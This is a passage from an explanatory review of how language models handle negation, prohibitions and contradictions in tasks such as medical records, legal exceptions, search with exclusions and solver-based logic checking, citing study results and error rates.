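The failures may be temporary. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from almost nothing to near-perfect within a year, and newer versions of Claude Opus rejected far more of Yang and Wang's flawed problems than older versions did. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI, expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test" (post quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*).

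The opposite reading is that success in mathematics does not carry over to other tasks. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* (2026), the AI critic Gary Marcus points out that Alpöge guided the work for months, and argues that current AI could not have done it alone. According to Anthropic, a version of Claude tried the problem earlier in the year and failed, though it raised the proven share of zeros that obey the hypothesis from 41.6% to 67.2%. Marcus also objects that the proof is enormous and that nobody has yet learned from it how to do mathematics better. The much shorter version came out three days later, which partly answers his complaint about length. His point about guidance is a good one for the Riemann hypothesis, but it does not apply to the unit distance proof.

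Yang and Wang's comparison of GPT-5.5 with Claude Opus 4.8 is more direct evidence on transfer, because the model that solved more of the ordinary problems was much worse at rejecting impossible ones.

Even so, Yudkowsky's condition applies to most of the failures in these studies. A program can generate any number of chains with hidden contradictions and check the answers, so developers can train models on them as they do on proofs. Failures of this kind will probably become rare in the strongest models when they can reason at length. But training may fix the tested cases without fixing similar ones. Adding easy boards to Bhatia's training data would probably fix his model's failure, but only because he knew which boards were missing.

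The question about Spain is harder to train for because the right answer depends on whether the person meant to write "not". No program can check that, and a model rewarded for always taking "not" literally would sometimes give a useless answer to someone who made a typo.

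## When can a model be relied on with negation and contradiction?

The best models of 2026 follow clearly worded negations when they can reason before answering, as their perfect scores on Bao and colleagues' rule problems showed. Errors are most likely with small models, quick answers and ambiguous wording. A missed "not" in a medical record or an insurance policy can do harm if it isn't caught before someone acts on it.

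### Prohibitions

The best-known figure on prohibitions comes from *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (Elkins and Chun, 2026). Hasan and colleagues cite it as showing that open models endorse prohibited actions 77% of the time, which is a broader claim than Elkins and Chun's measurement supports.

One study tested 16 models on 14 moral dilemmas. In one dilemma, a repairman can't afford surgery for his daughter and has the chance to rob a store. Each model had to agree or disagree with "He should rob the store" and, separately, with "He should not rob the store". Disagreeing with the second statement counted as endorsing the robbery.

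| Models | Counted as endorsing the action, "should" | Counted as endorsing the action, "should not" |
|---|---|---|
| Four small open models | 24% | 77% |
| Eight US commercial models | 25% | 34% |
| Four Chinese models | 37% | 21% |

The small models therefore disagreed with "should" 76% of the time and with "should not" 77% of the time. A model that always answered "disagree" would score 0% in the first column and 100% in the second without favouring robbery. The small models still failed, because adding "not" ought to change the answer and hardly did, but this is not evidence that they approve of forbidden acts.

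Two people also read 198 of the answers along with the models' reasons, and judged that 39 of the 102 counted endorsements were not genuine. Based on their labels, the estimated rate of genuine endorsement across all the models fell slightly, from 34% when the proposal said "should" to 26% when it said "should not".

Commercial models were steadier on average, but not on every dilemma. In the robbery dilemma, the US models' counted endorsement rose from 40% to 98%. All the models had to give a verdict before their reasons, so they could do little reasoning before answering. The reasoning version of Grok 4.1 was 57% less sensitive to wording than the ordinary version.

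The dilemmas concern other people's conduct, and Elkins and Chun say that they did not test whether models obey prohibitions themselves. Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, did test this, with one small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The model had to complete a phrase such as "The capital of France is" with one word, under an instruction not to use the expected word. If p is the probability of that word without the ban, the chance of a violation was roughly

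1 / (1 + e^(2.95 − 2.76p)).

This gives 5% when p is close to 0, 17% when p is 0.5 and 45% when p is close to 1. Yoon and colleagues found the same pattern with negated questions: models were most likely to repeat the answers they were confident in. However, Rana's prompt required a one-word answer and banned the best one, so the model had to break the ban or give a worse answer. A ban that leaves good alternatives may be easier to follow.

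*Don't Say It!* (2026) tested models with the party game Taboo, where players describe a word without saying certain related words. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b followed the rules in 72.2% of cases with reasoning turned off. With reasoning on, it no longer used the forbidden words themselves, only other forms of them. When software blocked forbidden words as the models wrote, Gemma 3 4B and gpt-oss-20b scored between 87.1% and 98.5%, and nearly all the remaining failures came from saying the target word.

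Software can enforce many other prohibitions. For example, someone who doesn't want a model to delete a file can remove its permission to delete files, which works even if the model misreads "do not".

### Medical notes and images

In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Evidence-Based Clinical Question Answering* (2025), GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, correctly answered 56.3% of questions about clinical guidelines, but only 31.6% of those whose answer was "No". One guideline stated that adding dry needling to physical therapy "provides no added benefit" for chronic neck pain. The model answered "Yes" when asked whether it provides additional benefit. A general preference for "Yes" would produce the same result, so the low score may not be entirely due to negation.

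A negation can also disappear before any reasoning starts. The diagnosis system in *NSIDDx* (2026) matches each patient's symptoms to a standard list of medical terms. In 26 cases, it matched a symptom the patient had denied to a term meaning that something was present. For example, "Denied: hemoptysis" (coughing up blood) became "Hemoptysis". The system then counted these terms as evidence for a diagnosis, so even perfect reasoning could lead to a wrong diagnosis.

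Recent systems can handle direct negation in text. *Can Jev Judge Radiology Reports?* (2026) tested whether Jev, the commercial system that also did well at choosing explanations, could compare claims with radiology reports. Jev got all 22 direct negations right, but it wrongly judged that "There is no evidence to suggest the absence of a left pleural effusion" contradicted a report of such an effusion (fluid around the lung). The researchers wrote these sentences for the test, so the results don't show how often Jev would make mistakes with ordinary reports.

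Models have more trouble with negation when images are involved. *CXR-ContraBench* showed models a chest X-ray and asked which finding was present. The options were a visible finding, the same finding with "No" in front of it, and a different finding. MedGemma 4B answered only 31.5% of 235 questions correctly. It chose the "No" option 153 times, for example answering "No consolidation" for a lung with visible consolidation. GPT-4o did this 25 times. Chain-of-thought prompts reduced these errors but didn't eliminate them, and they made performance worse on some questions about absent findings.

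A simple program repaired all 153 of MedGemma's reversals, raising its score to 96.6%. If the question asked what was present and the model chose "No X", the program changed the answer to "X". This was guaranteed to work on the test because the "No" option always denied the correct answer. In a real report, a model might correctly write "No edema", and the same rule would then add a false finding. The program is good at detecting that an answer doesn't fit the question, but someone would still have to look at the image to correct it.

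These medical studies count wrong answers and wrong records, but they do not measure harm to patients or how often a clinician would have noticed the error in time.

### Exceptions in laws and policies

Laws and insurance policies often contain exceptions to exceptions. Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, tested models on such rules, including an invented law about spacecraft crews:

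- A: crew members need 500 flight hours and a pilot's licence.
- B: people aged 60 or over are exempt.
- C: the age exemption does not apply to orbital missions.
- D: anyone with 1,000 flight hours is always exempt.

A person therefore qualifies if A is true, if B is true and C is false, or if D is true. A 59-year-old with 1,000 hours and no licence qualifies because D is true. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected this person in every attempt.

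In March 2026, Opus 4.6 got 61 of 68 spacecraft cases right, and all seven of its errors were wrongful rejections. Ten more attempts at each of those seven cases produced no correct answers. In April, a model with the same name, given the same prompt, got 67 right. Luck is unlikely to explain the improvement after 70 straight failures, so the model or the way Anthropic ran it had probably changed. Simpson and colleagues point out that a company can't rely on an accuracy figure that may change without notice, even if this change was for the better.

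The strongest models now make few errors of this kind. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 got all 68 spacecraft cases right. On 20 harder insurance cases, Opus 4.7 got 18 right, and GPT-5.4 got 19 at its default setting and all 20 when it reasoned first. In one case, Opus 4.7, Sonnet 4.6 and the default GPT-5.4 approved a claim that the policy did not cover, so not all the errors were wrongful rejections.

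Simpson and colleagues also report a perfect score for a rule engine made by Aethis, the company behind the study. That score means little, because the engine ran the same formal rules used as the answer key. A fairer comparison used 949 cases from LegalBench, a set of legal tasks written by other researchers. The engine was significantly more accurate than each of three frontier models, although the prompt format explained much of GPT-5.4's deficit. Aethis is testing its system on UK immigration cases, with solicitors making the decisions, but none of these figures come from that trial.

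Servantez, Lawsky and colleagues (2026), in *OpenExempt*, tested 13 models on US bankruptcy rules and found that, beyond the difficulty with exceptions, accuracy also dropped sharply when problems needed longer reasoning or contained obfuscating statements.

### Searches that exclude something

Many LLM systems search a collection of documents before they answer. A common search method, dense retrieval, turns the query and each document into lists of numbers and looks for documents whose numbers are close to the query's. A search for diabetes drugs other than insulin can return documents about insulin because the query mentions insulin. Those unwanted documents then go to the model that writes the answer. *E-SENS* (2026) describes this problem and proposes lowering the rank of documents that resemble the excluded topic.

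Abrishamchian, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Under Contradiction*, measured how much reversing a claim affects a search. They used an LLM to edit documents, producing about 63,000 pairs of original and edited versions. In one edit, a child's white blood cell count "often remains elevated" after an infection instead of returning to normal. Where the edit changed less than 2% of the text, a keyword search scored the original higher in 84% of pairs. Two dense retrievers did so in only 58% and 56% of pairs, close to chance.

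Abrishamchian and colleagues' result shows that reversing a claim barely changes the score a dense retriever gives it, so a person who wants only evidence against a claim can't rely on such a search to leave out the evidence for it. They conclude that dense retrievers can't reliably tell a document from its negation. But 50% is not necessarily a bad result here, because the queries weren't limited to one side of a question, and someone researching blood counts after infection may want both documents. The keyword search may also have preferred the originals only because they shared more words with the query.

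### Letting a solver do the logic

The main safeguard for problems with exact rules is to split the work. The model translates the text into formal statements, and a solver does the logic:

1. The model writes each premise as a formula.
2. The solver checks whether all the premises can be true together. If they can't, it reports a conflict and the process stops.
3. If they can, the solver adds the opposite of the proposed conclusion. If the statements now can't all be true, the conclusion follows from the premises.
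4. If the conclusion doesn't follow, the solver adds the conclusion itself instead. If the statements can't all be true, the premises rule the conclusion out. If they can, the premises leave the question open.

Without step 2, inconsistent premises would make step 3 approve any conclusion at all.

Suppose a ward's records contain three premises. If a patient takes warfarin, she has had a blood test this week (if A then B). This patient takes warfarin (A). She has not had a blood test this week (not B). There are four possible situations:

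| Takes warfarin (A) | Has had the test (B) | Premise "if A then B" | Premise "A" | Premise "not B" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | True | True | False |
| Yes | No | False | True | True |
| No | Yes | True | False | False |
| No | No | True | False | True |

No row makes all three premises true, so the solver reports a conflict. To find which premises are responsible, it removes each in turn. The first row makes the remaining two true when "not B" is removed, the second when "if A then B" is removed, and the fourth when "A" is removed. All three premises are therefore part of the conflict. If the record also gave the patient's age, removing it would not resolve the conflict, so the age is not part of it.

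When the records contain two separate conflicts, removing a single premise may not be enough. The program can then remove the premises one by one, putting each back only if the rest no longer conflict without it. The premises that remain form one complete conflict. Logic can't determine which of them is false, so a nurse would have to find out whether the patient missed her test, has stopped taking warfarin or had a test that nobody recorded.

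*Sequent-Prover* trains small models to work in this way with the Z3 solver. The researchers collected another model's attempts at a wide range of problems, kept those that reached the right answer and included a meaningful check by the solver, and trained Qwen models to imitate them. They then trained the models to prefer these attempts to failed or poorly supported ones. The table shows results on 7,254 problems, with four attempts at each.

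| Model size (parameters) | Accuracy per attempt, before | Accuracy per attempt, after | All four attempts right, before | All four attempts right, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 85.6% | 97.0% | 64.1% | 91.7% |
| 9 billion | 94.8% | 97.7% | 85.8% | 93.4% |
| 27 billion | 99.1% | 99.5% | 97.7% | 98.6% |

The smallest model gained the most, especially in consistency. But the problems come from 37 tests that include trivia and school arithmetic, so 97.0% does not measure how well the model finds contradictions. On 180 held-out problems from six of the tests, the smallest model's accuracy on a single attempt rose from 65.7% to 86.9%.

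### When the translation is wrong

A solver works only with the formulas it receives. It returns an error if a program won't run, so the model can try again, but it returns no error if the program runs and encodes the wrong problem. *Draft-and-Prune* (2026) uses this distinction to analyse failures.

In the warfarin example, suppose the model drops "not" from the last premise. The formulas are now "if A then B", "A" and "B", which can all be true together. The solver reports no conflict and proves that the patient has had her blood test. The proof is valid, but its last premise is the opposite of the original one.

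*Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026) lists adding or removing a negation among the known translation errors, along with reversing an "if–then" statement and confusing "all" with "some". *Instruct, Not Answer* (2026) mentions a subtler error, writing "like" in one formula and "likes" in another. The solver treats these as unrelated, so it would not detect the contradiction between a premise that Anna likes Ben and another that she doesn't.

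Faulty text is especially hard to translate faithfully. The system in *LeanSide* (2026) translates students' proofs into Lean to check them. Experts judged that it had misrepresented 18 of 1,038 correct steps (1.7%) and 22 of 117 incorrect ones (18.8%). In 12 cases, the student had made a small error, such as multiplying matrices of incompatible sizes, that made Lean reject the statement. The system corrected these errors despite instructions to preserve students' mistakes. A translator that does this with contradictory records could remove the conflict that the solver is supposed to find.

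*Beyond Compilation* (2026) examined 145 Lean translations that ran but failed an automatic review. Of these, 132 contained real translation errors. In some, the assumptions made the theorem vacuous, so proving it would establish nothing. The sample included only translations that had failed the review, so 132 out of 145 is not an overall error rate. People make translation errors too, as Brunello and colleagues found in FOLIO.

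One way to look for errors is to translate the formula back into English, turn that English into a new formula, and have a solver compare the two formulas. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (2026) does this with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. The comparison can reveal an unstable translation, but it can miss a dropped "not". If the first formula lacks the "not", an accurate English version will lack it too, and so will the second formula, so the two formulas will match. Catching the error requires comparing the new English sentence with the original.

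*Sequent-Prover* acknowledges that no automatic check can guarantee that a translation preserves the meaning. Solvers are therefore most useful when many cases share the same rules. Experts can check the formal version of an immigration rule once, test it on difficult cases and use it for thousands of applicants. Each doctor's note, however, needs its own translation, and checking that may take longer than reading the note.

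### Cheaper checks

A user without a solver can check a model's answer by asking the question in both positive and negated form. If the model answers "Yes" to both "Is it true that the patient is allergic?" and "Is it false that the patient is allergic?", at least one answer is wrong. Suppose a model gets each version wrong 10% of the time and the errors are independent. The answers will conflict in 18% of cases, which a person can review. In only 1% of cases will both be wrong, and the check will miss these because the answers don't conflict. In practice, one misunderstanding may cause both errors, which would make missed errors more common.

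Scoring a model separately on questions whose answer is "Yes" and questions whose answer is "No" is a good way to expose a bias towards one answer. Hasan and colleagues did this for 29 models and took the lower of each model's two scores. Only nine models beat chance. Elkins and Chun recommend asking a question in both its original and negated forms and flagging inconsistent answers, but they have not tested whether this improves decisions. For the negated form, "Is it false that…?" is safer than "Is it not correct that…?", which is ambiguous.

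Stating instructions positively often helps, though other features of the wording matter too. Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, asked models for answers with an exact number of words. These are the average results for eleven models:

| Instruction | Followed |
|---|---|
| Do not fail to answer using exactly N words | 50.1% |
| Answer using exactly N words | 49.5% |
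| Avoid giving an answer that is not exactly N words | 46.9% |
| Never use more or fewer than N words | 40.8% |
| Do not use more or fewer than N words | 39.0% |
| Avoid using any number of words other than N | 28.9% |

The double negative in the first row did as well as the plain instruction, perhaps because it contains the words "using exactly N words". In another experiment with nine models, a positive instruction with the number at the end worked only 36.7% of the time, compared with 54.9% for the plain version and 33.8% for the last version in the table. A short, direct instruction is therefore a better aim than just avoiding "not". Some prohibitions, such as an order not to mention a planned merger, also have no positive form.

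Warning the model about negation has produced smaller gains. The warnings Barreto and Jana tested in *This is not a Disimprovement* raised overall accuracy by at most 3.17 percentage points. A warning can also lower accuracy. When Simpson and colleagues told Claude Opus 4.6 to consider each exemption separately, its accuracy fell from 89.7% to 64.7%. Its wrongful rejections fell from seven to four, but it wrongly approved 20 people.

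Only indirect evidence supports asking a model to check the premises before it answers. He and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 was better at identifying conflicting instructions when asked than at mentioning them unprompted, so asking separately should reveal more conflicts. They did not test whether asking first would improve the final response.

Letting a model decline to answer also helps, provided the option describes the problem. In Yang and Wang's retest, offering "flawed" instead of "cannot solve" helped most models reject impossible problems, though most also solved fewer of the solvable ones. Models in Elkins and Chun's study had no such option and could only agree or disagree, and human readers judged 23 of the 198 answers to be uncertain, refusals or invalid. When Elkins and Chun tried GPT-4o-mini in place of the human readers, it never used those categories.

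### Will anything catch the error?

These checks reduce errors but don't eliminate them, so a user also needs to know what happens to an error that gets through.

| Task | Later check | Errors it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Proving a theorem in Lean | Lean rejects invalid steps | A theorem that differs from the one intended |
| Writing without certain words | A program searches the text | The same idea in other words |
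| Deciding who is eligible under a law | Experts test the formal rules, and applicants can appeal | Wrong facts about an applicant who doesn't appeal |
| Searching with an exclusion | The reader sees unwanted documents | Relevant documents that the search left out |
| Turning a doctor's notes into coded data | None, unless someone rereads the notes | A denied symptom recorded as present |

In the first two tasks, a program can check every answer before anyone uses it, so most failures only waste time. In the eligibility and search tasks, the checks catch only some errors. An audit may find a wrongful approval, but a person who is wrongly rejected may accept the decision and never learn that an exemption applied.

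The last task is the most dangerous because the error looks like ordinary data. A doctor who reads "hemoptysis" in a coded record has no reason to suspect that the patient denied it. Even a second model that reasons well can't find the mistake from the coded record alone, so any check has to use the original notes.

Contradictions need similar care. If a patient's record lists a penicillin allergy in one line and no penicillin allergy in another, a model that picks one line without mentioning the other gives the doctor an answer that looks certain. A safer system would show both lines and let the doctor ask the patient.
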